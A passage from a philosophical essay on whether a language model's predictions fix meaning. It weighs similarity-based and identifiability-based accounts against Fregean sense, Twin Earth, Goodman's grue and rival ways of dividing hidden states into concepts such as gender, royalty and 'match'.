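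They tested the idea on networks that sorted 627 colour samples, which make 196,251 pairs, into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways. Three used measurements of reflected light, written as 12 decimal numbers, as 96 binary digits, or as bumps of activity spread over several units. The fourth gave only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. For each encoding, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

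Networks with the same kind of input had correlations above 0.87. Across the three kinds based on light, all the correlations were above 0.8, while correlations involving the fourth kind were somewhat lower. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 when their inputs were of the same kind. The correlation between networks that received light measurements and networks that received list numbers was only about 0.3, which the researchers thought was probably due to shorter training.

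The agreement between "species" is less striking given how much the networks had in common. Two of the three light-based inputs were almost perfectly correlated before any training, and both had a correlation of about 0.6 with the third. All the networks also learned the same five categories. If two networks put the samples of each colour in a tight cluster and arranged the five clusters alike, they would have a correlation near 1 even if they ordered the shades of red quite differently. However, the hidden layers did not merely copy their inputs. In the second experiment, their average correlation with the inputs was 0.23 for light measurements and 0.33 for list numbers.

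Churchland called the method a decisive answer. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it compares patterns of neural activity, and similar patterns need not have similar contents. The dimensions of a network's activation space are neurons, while the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or colour. Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, though one of them also believes that rocks are alive and at least as abstract as the natural numbers. They doubt that these two people have similar concepts of a rock, despite the agreement on three dimensions.

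This reply does not fully apply to Laakso and Cottrell, who compare distances without interpreting the axes. But Fodor and Lepore have another argument that is harder to answer. As they understand Churchland, the dimensions get their meaning from causal relations with the world, so the redness dimension represents redness because red things affect it. They ask why the concept of a dog could not get its meaning directly from dogs in the same way, regardless of its position in a space. Newman similarly asked Russell why we should know only one relation directly.

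The dispute also bears on theories that explain representation by structural resemblance. Townsend (2023) describes their central idea as a systematic correspondence between the relations among representations and the organisation of the things represented. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, holds that cognitive scientists who model the mind with neural networks are committed to a theory of this kind. Newman's argument implies that any set of vectors resembles any equally large set of things under some pair of relations. A resemblance theory must therefore specify the relations on both sides, for example distance between vectors and similarity in colour. Even then, a good match may mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that representational similarity analysis, which compares brains and networks by much the same method that Laakso and Cottrell used,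 can lead researchers to wrong conclusions about how the systems work.

### Where the reply needs a metric

Linear identifiability supports much of Laakso and Cottrell's reply. They assume each point is labeled with the stimulus that produced it, and the linear theorem likewise matches vectors by context. The theorem also lets us compare models without knowing what their axes mean, and Marconato and colleagues extend it to models with different numbers of dimensions.

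The theorem does not determine the distances between token vectors. Shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale leave the correlation between two models' distances unchanged, but shears can change it. The original toy model and its sheared copy make identical predictions, yet the correlation between their distances over all six pairs of words is 0.44. If we instead stretched the original token vectors strongly along the line from "king" to "woman", and adjusted the context vectors to match, the correlation would fall close to zero.

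We could distort the colour networks' hidden vectors in the same way without changing their answers. The networks' agreement about colours therefore does not guarantee the high correlations, which are evidence about what training tends to produce.

A version of the reply without a metric would count two networks as having the same structure if one linear map, possibly with a shift, carries every labelled point in the first to the point with the same label in the second. This would be a demanding test for the colour networks. Their 627 samples and three hidden units give 1,881 numbers, of which linear maps preserve 1,872, or 1,869 if a shift is allowed. For 627 generic sentences in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, linear maps preserve none of the numbers, so any two such sets of linearly independent vectors would pass.

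This version answers the objection that different networks have no common dimensions, at least for language models with the same vocabulary. The log-odds between pairs of tokens give every equivalent model the same dimensions, named by those tokens. But this version can't support Churchland's original proposal, because linear maps can change which of two points is closer to a third. We could say that two models place "red", "purple" and "green" in linearly equivalent positions, but not that "red" is closer in meaning to "purple" than to "green" in both.

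## Fregean sense

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, the first as it appears in the evening and the second as it appears in the morning. Writers use the names differently, so a good language model's predictions distinguish them. This suggests that the predictions determine what the logician Gottlob Frege called *sense*, rather than reference or bare structure.

Frege introduced the notion of sense in 1892 to explain how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be news to someone who already knows that Hesperus is Hesperus. Both names refer to Venus, so the difference between the two statements can't come from the names' *reference*, the object they stand for. Frege attributed it to their *sense*, or "mode of presentation". He compared this to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon corresponds to the reference, the image inside the telescope to the sense, and the image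 on the observer's retina to a private idea. The telescope image shows the Moon from only one place, but several people can look at it.

Sense has four jobs:

- It explains why two names for the same thing can differ in cognitive value, meaning what we learn from sentences that contain them.
- It determines reference, so expressions with the same sense can't refer to different things.
- Speakers share it, since anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp it.
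- It composes. The sense of a sentence, which Frege called a thought, depends on the senses of its parts.

### The case for sense in the predictions

Suppose that "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus, are each a single token. In a model without token biases whose context vectors span the space, the names are equally probable in every context if and only if their token vectors are equal. If even one context favours one name, as "The Greeks called the evening star" should favour "Hesperus", the vectors differ in every such model that gives the same probabilities. The names also affect predictions differently when they appear in the context. "Hesperus appears in the" should make "evening" more probable, and "Phosphorus appears in the" should favour "morning".

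In Frege's telescope analogy, one model's coordinates are like the retinal image, because another model with the same predictions can have different coordinates. The equivalence class is like the image in the telescope, because anyone who has the predictions can work it out.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) compares a language model's vector space with eight properties of sense taken from Frege's writings. For example, a word can have a representation without referring to anything, and it has the same representation whenever it occurs in the same context. Schüle thinks the only disputable property is that grasping a sense requires competence in the language. Schüle also holds that a vector has meaning only in relation to the others. This view suits an equivalence class better than one model's coordinates. In an earlier seminar talk, Boleda (2017) more cautiously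 proposed that vectors learned from text give linguists a way to study the aspects of sense that formal semantics has neglected.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the related distributional hypothesis, that a word's distribution across a body of text can represent its meaning. Grindrod answers the objection that distributions aren't meanings by arguing that statistical analysis can uncover latent variables, which may be properties of meaning. But Grindrod doesn't think that vectors alone make a model's words meaningful, because that depends on the words belonging to a language that people already use.

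Paperno (2026), in *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, looks for sense and reference inside particular models. In the main experiment, models that process images and text answered whether one object was to the left or right of another. Some directions in their activations encoded an object's position, regardless of which object the question asked about. Others encoded whether an object was the one to be located or the landmark, regardless of its position. Changing the position directions reversed the models' judgements up to 75–94% of the time. Paperno treats position as a property of the referent and the object's role in the question as a component of sense. This separates facts about a scene from the form of a question, which is not quite Frege's distinction, because "the red circle" presents the circle in the same way whether we ask where it is or use it as a landmark.

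### Differences that sense ignores

A language model's predictions distinguish "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus", but they also distinguish words that Frege would have said have the same sense. He held that replacing "horse" with "steed" does not change the thought, yet "steed" is more probable in a medieval romance than in a racing report. The model also predicts the tokens "king" and "King" differently, because "King" is more common at the start of a sentence.

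Differences in frequency alone are easier to deal with. Suppose writers use "sofa" twice as often as "couch" in every context, so that the log-odds are always log 2. In a model with biases, the two words have the same vector and different biases, provided that the differences between context vectors span the space. In a model without biases, they must have different vectors, although the predictions are the same. We could avoid this dependence on the architecture by ignoring any difference in log-odds that is constant across contexts.

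Variation in log-odds across contexts doesn't distinguish differences in sense from differences in style. The log-odds of "steed" against "horse" vary from one context to another, just as those of "Hesperus" against "Phosphorus" do, so someone would have to decide which variations are merely stylistic. A common test for sameness of sense is whether a person who understands both words could rationally accept a sentence containing one and reject the same sentence with the other. The probabilities don't measure this, because they are about how likely a writer is to choose each word.

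*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) uses Frege's distinction between sense and reference to test whether models give consistent answers when different expressions present the same thing. A model that separates "Hesperus" from "Phosphorus" should still give the same answer when asked whether each orbits the Sun. Frege wanted to explain how the two names can present the same planet as well as how they differ, so separating them is not enough.

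### The same text with different referents

In Putnam's Twin Earth case, Earth and Twin Earth have the same texts, but "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If the equivalence class of models that predict those texts were the sense of "water", one sense would have two referents, which is impossible if sense determines reference.

In *Meaning and reference* (1973), Putnam used the case to argue against holding two assumptions together: that knowing a word's meaning is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines what the word applies to. A follower of Frege can keep the second assumption by saying that the two communities grasp different senses, even if nothing inside their heads differs. But this reply makes things worse for the proposal, because the communities would then grasp different senses even though their texts are the same.

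Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, imagine a more extreme case, a language called English* that has the same syntax as English but a wildly different interpretation. They argue that, if everything else stayed the same, a model trained on English* would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on English. But keeping everything else the same is difficult. People who used "rain" for sunshine would not write that rain had flooded the streets unless their other words had also changed meaning to compensate, as in Putnam's permutation argument. Twin Earth avoids this difficulty because nobody there can tell the liquids apart.

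A model can also learn to predict strings that have no meaning. Grindrod gives the example of a sophisticated artificial language that nobody has interpreted, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that similar models work on protein data. If such a model predicts the next amino acid using softmax, each amino acid has a predictive profile and the model belongs to an equivalence class. But amino acids have no sense, so having a predictive profile is not sufficient for having a sense.

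Schüle accepts that models trained only on text have no direct reference, but notes that Frege allowed sense without reference. Frege's example, "the least rapidly convergent series", refers to nothing because for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly. But the phrase sets a condition that a series would have to meet, which is why we can prove that none does. A predictive profile sets no condition on anything outside the text. The philosopher Michael Dummett described sense as a means of determining a reference, and on that reading a profile isn't a sense.

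### Frege's own permutation argument

Frege met a similar problem when he tried to derive arithmetic from logic. In section 10 of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893), he considers *value-ranges*, the objects he used to define numbers. His Axiom V gives a criterion of identity for them: two functions have the same value-range exactly when they have the same value for every argument, as x² − x and x(x − 1) do. But the axiom does not settle whether a value-range is identical to an object described in another way, such as Julius Caesar.

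Bentzen (2019), in *Frege on Referentiality and Julius Caesar in Grundgesetze Section 10*, reconstructs Frege's argument as follows. Take any assignment of objects to the names of value-ranges that satisfies Axiom V. Let h be a rearrangement of all the objects that moves at least one value-range, and let every name that referred to a now refer to h(a). Since h(a) = h(b) exactly when a = b, two names refer to the same object after the change exactly when they did before. Axiom V is still satisfied, so it can't determine which objects the names refer to. (Bentzen assumes for the sake of argument that the axiom is consistent. Bertrand Russell later derived a contradiction from it in Frege's system.)

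Frege regarded truth values as two objects, the True and the False, and used the argument to show that he could identify them with value-ranges. A rearrangement can swap each of them with the value-range of a different function, so the identification does not contradict the axiom. He then stipulated which value-ranges they were. Bentzen argues that Frege was trying only to give every sentence of his system a truth value, not to find a unique referent for every name. Scholars also disagree about whether Frege reinterprets symbols or permutes objects. In *Frege's permutation argument revisited*, Wehmeier and Schroeder-Heister argue that he permutes objects.

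Context vectors have a criterion of identity of the same form. Under the diversity condition, f(x) = f(x′) exactly when the model gives every token the same probability in both contexts. Any one-to-one map of the vectors, even a nonlinear one, preserves this criterion, but the softmax rule narrows the maps to linear ones. Similarly, a rule that two words have the same sense exactly when they have the same profile would let us determine whether two senses are the same, but not what they are or what they present.

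### One sense and many corpora

The linear theorem puts models with the same predictions in the same class, but people who share a language don't read the same texts. "Hesperus" has different profiles in a collection of Greek poetry and a collection of astronomy papers, so the two collections give different classes. Schüle expects sufficiently large models trained on enough data to have similar representations, and observes that they agree on the capital of France. But models can agree on such facts and still differ in many other ways.

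Frege tolerated differences in the sense people attach to a name in everyday language, as long as the reference stayed the same. One person may understand "Aristotle" as the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander, and another as the teacher of Alexander who was born in Stagira. Someone who identifies sense with an equivalence class can't use sameness of reference as a standard without first explaining reference in some other way.

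Translation is a harder case because the linear theorem compares only models with a common vocabulary. "Abendstern" is German for "evening star", and the two expressions should have the same sense, but no equivalence class under the theorem contains both an English model and a German one.

### Composition and its limits

If the sense of a whole depends only on the senses of its parts, replacing a part with another that has the same sense can't change the sense of the whole. Final-layer vectors don't satisfy this principle. The contexts "It is raining and he is the" and "It is sunny and he is the" can have the same vector, but if we add "king. What is the weather?" to both, a good model will give different answers.

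Relational linearity provides a limited form of composition. A relationally linear query acts like a function that turns the vector of a text into the vector of the text followed by the query. If two texts have equal vectors, they must therefore still have equal vectors after the query is added to both, so the question about the weather can't be relationally linear here. Relational linearity also does not explain how the vector for "Hesperus is a planet" depends on the senses of "Hesperus" and "is a planet".

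We could instead represent a text by the probabilities of all its possible continuations, which the next-token predictions also determine. For any text s, query q and further text z,

p(z | s, q) = p(q, z | s) / p(q | s).

If two texts give each continuation the same probability, they still do so after we add the same query to both. This version satisfies the substitution principle for added text, but so does any distribution over strings, including strings of amino acids. It also reveals little about ordinary words, since hardly any two words, probably not even "sofa" and "couch", can be swapped in every text without changing some probability.

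### Intensions and inferential roles

Some philosophers replace Frege's sense with an *intension*, a function from possible worlds to what an expression applies to in each. *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives the example of Quine's terms "cordate" (a creature with a heart) and "renate" (a creature with a kidney). Both terms apply to the same creatures in the actual world, but in some possible worlds, some creatures have hearts and no kidneys. Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1947 that intensions behave in many ways like senses.

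The philosopher David Chalmers developed a version of Fregean sense called the *epistemic intension*. Its inputs are scenarios, the ways the world could turn out to be for all we can know a priori, without investigating it. Roughly, the epistemic intension of "water" picks out the clear, drinkable liquid in the speaker's surroundings. The word has the same intension on Earth and Twin Earth, but it refers to different liquids because the surroundings differ. Twin Earth is therefore no objection to the claim that texts determine epistemic intensions.

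A model can provide something similar in words. We could give it the context "If the liquid in the lakes turns out to be XYZ, then water is" and compare the probabilities of "XYZ" and "H₂O". Every equivalent model gives the same result. But this procedure uses descriptions instead of scenarios and words instead of the things they apply to, so it presupposes the meanings of those words. The probabilities also reflect how writers tend to complete such sentences, while Chalmers's intensions depend on rational judgement.

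Epistemic intensions also differ from sense by making too few distinctions to explain cognitive value, while predictive profiles differ by making too many. Every truth that we can know a priori has the same epistemic intension, so "2 + 2 = 4" has the same one as a difficult theorem, although the theorem can teach us something.

*Inferential role*, also called conceptual role, is closer to what a text distribution contains. On this view, an expression's meaning depends on its role in reasoning. For instance, "and" means what it does because we may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and may infer each of them from "A and B". *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) treats inferential and referential semantics as separate things that one might attribute to a model. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) appeals to conceptual role to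 argue that models can have meaning without reference.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electrical gate that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same structure as the rules for "and". In their view, "and" expresses conjunction only when it connects propositions, and a model's outputs do not express propositions because the model lacks the necessary intentions. A supporter of inferential role semantics can answer that the sentences on either side of "and" also have roles in reasoning, which the inputs of a switch do not. The two sides disagree about whether those roles are enough without intentions.

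Inference also differs from prediction. "Venus is a planet" follows from "Venus is a planet and Mars is a planet", but few writers would draw that conclusion explicitly, so it is an improbable continuation. A popular fallacy may be much more probable. Text contains many proofs, arguments and corrections, so a model's predictions can carry a good deal of information about inferential roles. But using that information requires a way to distinguish what a sentence entails from what people usually write after it.

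Whether a code means the same as the word it replaces depends on the kind of word. If the code for "and" has the same role in reasoning as "and" does in English, a supporter of inferential-role semantics can accept that it means "and". The code for "Hesperus" is more difficult, because even a complete account of its role among other codes would leave out the planet that "Hesperus" names.

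## Concepts and rival ways of dividing the hidden states

Several papers present their identifiability theorems as results about concepts, not about senses or referents. This seems more modest, because a variable can separate texts about royals from texts about commoners without picking out any particular king. But a set of variables can carry all the information in a concept even if none of them represents that concept. For example, if we know someone's gender and whether they are either a royal man or a common woman, we can work out whether they are royal, although neither fact alone is about royalty.

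### How "concept" enters the theorems

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu and colleagues define a concept as a discrete latent variable whose values each correspond to a distinct, human-interpretable attribute, such as a tense or a topic. Their theorem describes how a model's representations relate to these concepts. But the proof never uses the requirement that the attributes be human-interpretable, so the same formula holds for variables that no human could interpret. The conclusion is about concepts only because of the definition, and the theorem gives no evidence that the variables behind real text are interpretable. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' 2025 theorem, which starts by treating human-interpretable concepts as the latent variables that generate text.

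Other definitions don't require concepts to be interpretable. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) defines a concept as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable, with gender and profession as examples. This avoids assuming the conclusion, but it lets any random variable define a concept, however strange.

### Three pairs of variables behind the same text

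Suppose the hidden state behind a text combines gender and royalty, as in the toy model. Let *match* be a third variable that is "yes" for royal men and non-royal women and "no" for everyone else.

| State | Gender | Royalty | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal male | male | royal | yes |
| Royal female | female | royal | no |
| Common male | male | common | no |
| Common female | female | common | yes |

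Any two of these variables determine the third, so gender and match carry exactly the same information as gender and royalty.

Rearranging the joint states, along with their probabilities, doesn't change the distribution of text. Four states have 24 rearrangements. Eight of them keep gender and royalty as the two variables, since we can list the variables in either order and swap the names of each one's values (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Of the other 16, eight give gender and match, and eight give royalty and match. For example, swapping "royal female" with "common female" keeps gender but turns royalty into match.

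The conditions of the theorem in *Concept Component Analysis* do not distinguish between these pairs. Apart from the diversity condition, which concerns token vectors, they involve only the joint state, so they hold for gender and match whenever they hold for gender and royalty. The number of rival divisions also grows quickly with the number of variables. Three yes-or-no variables have eight joint states, which can be rearranged in 40,320 ways. Of these, 48 only reorder the variables or swap their values, so there are 840 different ways to divide the states into three yes-or-no variables.

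According to *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, a representation of a concept should ideally be *complete*, so that we can extract everything relevant to the concept from it, and *exclusive*, so that we can't extract anything else. A representation of the joint state is complete for royalty but not exclusive, because it also reveals gender. These ideals help us judge a representation once we have chosen a concept, but a representation of match could meet them for match just as well as a representation of royalty could for royalty.

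### Grue emeralds and Minnesotan weather

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why it is hard to dismiss match as an artificial compound of gender and royalty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" in the same contrived-looking way, as applying to grue things examined before t and bleen things not examined before t. Similarly, someone who started with gender and match could define royals as men who match and women who don't.

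Goodman's riddle is about prediction. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different predictions about emeralds first examined after t. Rearranging the hidden states changes neither the text nor its predictions, but the riddle does arise for probes. Among men, "royal" and "match" apply to the same people, so a probe trained only on texts about men could be detecting either. On texts about women, a royalty detector and a match detector would give opposite answers.

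Goodman's solution was to prefer predicates that are better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used them more often in past predictions. "Royal" is much better entrenched than "match". There is some evidence of this in the text, since English has a common word for royals and none for people who match. But entrenchment depends on a language's history, so a community that had always classified people by match would reach a different answer.

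David Miller used a similar example against attempts to measure how close a theory is to the truth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, weather is "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather makes one mistake. In the new vocabulary, the weather is "hot, minnesotan, arizonan" and the forecast is "cold, not minnesotan, not arizonan", so the same forecast makes three mistakes. Similarly, mistaking a king for a queen is one error if we describe people by gender and royalty, but two if we describe them by gender and match. Which states are neighbours depends on the division, so we can't use neighbours to choose the division unless we have an independent way to identify them.

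### Independence

Independent component analysis would choose the pair of variables that are statistically independent. *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (Yeredor, 2010) adapts the method to variables with finitely many values. For yes-or-no variables, the paper considers mixtures formed by "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Match is the negation of the exclusive or of "male" and "royal".

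Yeredor proves that independent sources can be recovered from such mixtures, up to their order, exactly when none of them is split evenly between its values. To see why, suppose 10% of people are royal, regardless of gender. Then 10% of men match (the royal ones), and 90% of women match (the common ones). Match therefore depends on gender, and would be independent of it only if half of all people were royal. By the same argument, match is independent of royalty exactly when half of all people are male.

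| | Royal male | Royal female | Common male | Common female | Independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 6% | 4% | 54% | 36% | gender and royalty |
| Text B | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% | gender and royalty; royalty and match |
| Text C | 48% | 8% | 12% | 32% | gender and match |

The independence criterion selects gender and royalty in text A but doesn't distinguish between two pairs in text B. In text C, which might be a chronicle where most men are kings and most women are commoners, it selects gender and match.

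A preference for simple causal structure gives the same results here. Li and colleagues describe methods that favour few causal links among the hidden variables, and find that the success of causal constraints depends strongly on the training task. In text C, gender and match need no causal link, but gender and royalty do. Independence is therefore a good guide only if we already have reason to think the concepts we want are independent, and gender and royalty may well not be independent in real text.

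### Sparsity

Sparsity also depends on how common the states are. Suppose we count the rarer value of each variable as active and prefer the pair with the fewest active variables on average. In text A, the average is 0.5 for gender and royalty, 0.52 for royalty and match, and 0.82 for gender and match. In text C, gender and match have the lowest average, 0.6, compared with 0.84 for gender and royalty.

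The version of sparsity in *Concept Component Analysis* helps even less. It applies to the probabilities of the values, each of which has its own feature. Any variable's probabilities add up to one, so the total for any pair of variables is two in every context, and a penalty on the total is the same for all three pairs. The penalty would be lower if we didn't divide the states at all, because a single variable with the four values "royal male", "royal female" and so on has a total of one. Real training doesn't force the learned features to behave like exact probabilities, so the penalty may have some effect, but it doesn't favour royalty over match.

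### Interventions and filtered data

It is hard to discover which variables are the real ones by changing one and holding the others fixed, because we first have to decide what the others are. Changing a king into a queen changes gender and keeps royalty fixed, but it also changes match. To change gender while keeping match fixed, we would have to change a king into a common woman.

*Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023) relies on such a contrast. To find the part of a model's representation that encodes sex, it compares the prompts "a man" and "a woman", assuming that the other concept has the same distribution under both. This assumption is reasonable if the other concept is royalty, since both prompts mostly suggest commoners. It fails if the other concept is match, because common men don't match and common women do.

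Philosophers of causation have found the same problem outside language. Peter Spirtes showed that two different sets of variables can describe one causal system equally well. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models, a standard tool for representing causes, and examines how far interventions or a preference for simplicity can help us choose between such sets. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, proposes that an intervention is well defined only if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. On that view, we need to know which effect interests us before interventions can help us choose variables.

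Facts about the world can still favour one division. A coronation makes a common man or a common woman royal by much the same ceremony. To make everyone match, we would have to crown the common men and depose the royal women, which takes two different procedures. This is a good reason to treat royalty as a causal variable and match as a by-product, but it depends on knowing what coronations do, which is not included in the probabilities of the four states.

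Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, replace interventions with filtering. They assume that each observation comes from a vector z of continuous hidden variables. An *atomic concept* is a direction a in the space of these vectors, and the value of the concept for an observation is u = a·z. A researcher has an unfiltered dataset and several datasets filtered for particular values of some concepts. Filtering is imprecise, so a dataset filtered for the value b contains observations with nearby values too:

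p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(u − b)²/2σ²), where σ measures the imprecision.

For a single concept, the main idea of the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose the concept is formality, and one dataset is filtered for the value b₁ and another for b₂. Dividing one distribution by the other cancels p(z), however complicated it is, and taking logarithms leaves

log [p_b₁(z) / p_b₂(z)] = u(b₁ − b₂)/σ² + constant.

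Any model that fits both datasets must give the same ratio for each observation. If another model assigns the values u′, these must equal a multiple of u plus a constant. The filtered data therefore determine formality up to its scale and zero point, even if the map from hidden variables to observations is highly nonlinear.

The full theorem covers n atomic concepts with linearly independent directions. It typically needs n + 1 filtered datasets and the unfiltered one, and for any two concepts, some dataset must be filtered for one and not the other. The datasets don't need labels saying which concepts they were filtered for. Seven datasets are enough to recover five concepts from a 1,000-dimensional hidden space, while methods that recover the whole space need about 1,000 datasets. In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values had an R² of 0.94 to 0.99 with the true ones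 and a mean correlation of 0.86 to 0.98.

This is the strongest of the results about choosing concepts, but the filters determine which concepts are chosen. The theorem recovers nothing outside the span of the filtered concepts, so someone who filters only for gender cannot tell whether the remaining variable is royalty or match. Someone who filters for match would recover it if it is a direction in the hidden space. Liu and colleagues also object that treating text as continuous may not suit language. The theorem does not directly cover yes-or-no variables, such as gender and royalty in this example.

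Rajendran and colleagues also steered the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA towards true answers, using differences between its representations of true and false answers. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier method they tried. This does not test the theorem, because they assumed that the model already had a linear representation of truth. The labelled answers served as a filter, so anything else that distinguished the true answers from the false ones, such as a more cautious tone, would also have affected the steering direction.

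### Linear decodability

The last criterion is to prefer variables that a linear probe can detect. This rules out match in the two-dimensional toy model, because no linear probe can separate "king" and "woman" from "queen" and "man" in that model or any equivalent one. Unlike Goodman's entrenchment, this reason for preferring gender and royalty comes from the model's predictions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a related proposal that genuine properties occupy *convex* regions of a space of qualities. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its points. In the toy model, royalty and gender each divide the plane into convex halves, but match occupies two opposite quarters, which together are not convex.

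The toy model gives another reason to prefer gender and royalty over gender and match. In the contexts (2,0) and (−2,0), "male" and "match" each have a probability of 50%, but "royal" has a probability of about 98% in the first and 2% in the second. The separate probabilities of gender and match therefore don't determine the context vector, while those of gender and royalty do. The formula in *Concept Component Analysis* holds for gender and royalty but not for gender and match.

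This success depends on a special feature of the toy model. In every context, its logits satisfy

king + woman = queen + man,

so gender and royalty are independent given the context. A different text might make gender and match independent in every context instead. A two-dimensional model of that text could have axes for gender and match, and then no linear probe could detect royalty.

With more dimensions, all three variables can be decodable. Suppose the representation consists of the log-probabilities of all four states, as in the 2025 theorem of Liu and colleagues before the matrix A mixes them. Suppose also that each context gives one state a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each. The log-probabilities are then about −0.03 for the selected state and −4.61 for the others. To detect match, we can add the log-probabilities of "royal male" and "common female". The sum is about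 −4.64 with a match and −9.21 without one, so a threshold of −7 separates the two cases. The same method detects gender and royalty.

The four vectors no longer lie in a plane, so a linear probe can divide them in any way. The model's own representation may or may not keep this property, depending on A. In the toy model, A removes the direction needed for match. Language models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so linear decodability probably rules out few ways of dividing such a small set of states.

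*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which a collection of prediction tasks determines a "concept subspace" but not the axes within it. For example, rotating the toy model's axes by 45 degrees within the same subspace gives one axis from "woman" to "king" and another from "man" to "queen", and neither is gender or royalty.

### What would count as recovering royalty

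Whether the equivalence class recovers the concept of royalty also depends on what distinguishes one concept from another. On one view, a concept is a capacity to discriminate, and the concept of royalty is the capacity to separate royals from commoners. The toy model's equivalence class then recovers royalty, since every model in it has a suitable probe. But if we allow nonlinear tests, it also recovers match, because the product of the two original coordinates is positive for "king" and "woman" and negative for the other two words. A defender of this view would have to say which tests count. They would also have to explain how sorting texts, which is what a probe does, relates to sorting people. For example, a probe might classify an article that calls Elvis Presley "the King" as royal, which could be correct for the article's wording even though Presley was not royalty.

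If concepts differ by their inferential roles, we need to know what follows from being royal. We can't tell from the four states alone, because royalty and match play symmetrical roles in the definitions. A larger text breaks the symmetry. Kings and queens both live in palaces, while the people who match include kings and common women, who mostly live in different places. The predictions contain much of this information, so the equivalence class comes closest to recovering the concept on the inferential-role view. That view still needs a way to separate inferences from common continuations, and to decide which inferences belong to the concept, since someone can understand what a queen is without knowing where she lives.

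On a third view, the concept of royalty is the one that refers to the property of being royal. Putnam's permutations then apply to the variables as well as to the words. In a world with equally many royal and common women, a community could use "queen" for the common women and "woman" for the royal ones, and adjust the rest of its vocabulary to compensate. Its texts and models could be the same as ours. But the variable that groups "king" with "queen" would group royal men with common women, so the equivalence class that recovers royalty from our texts would recover match from theirs.
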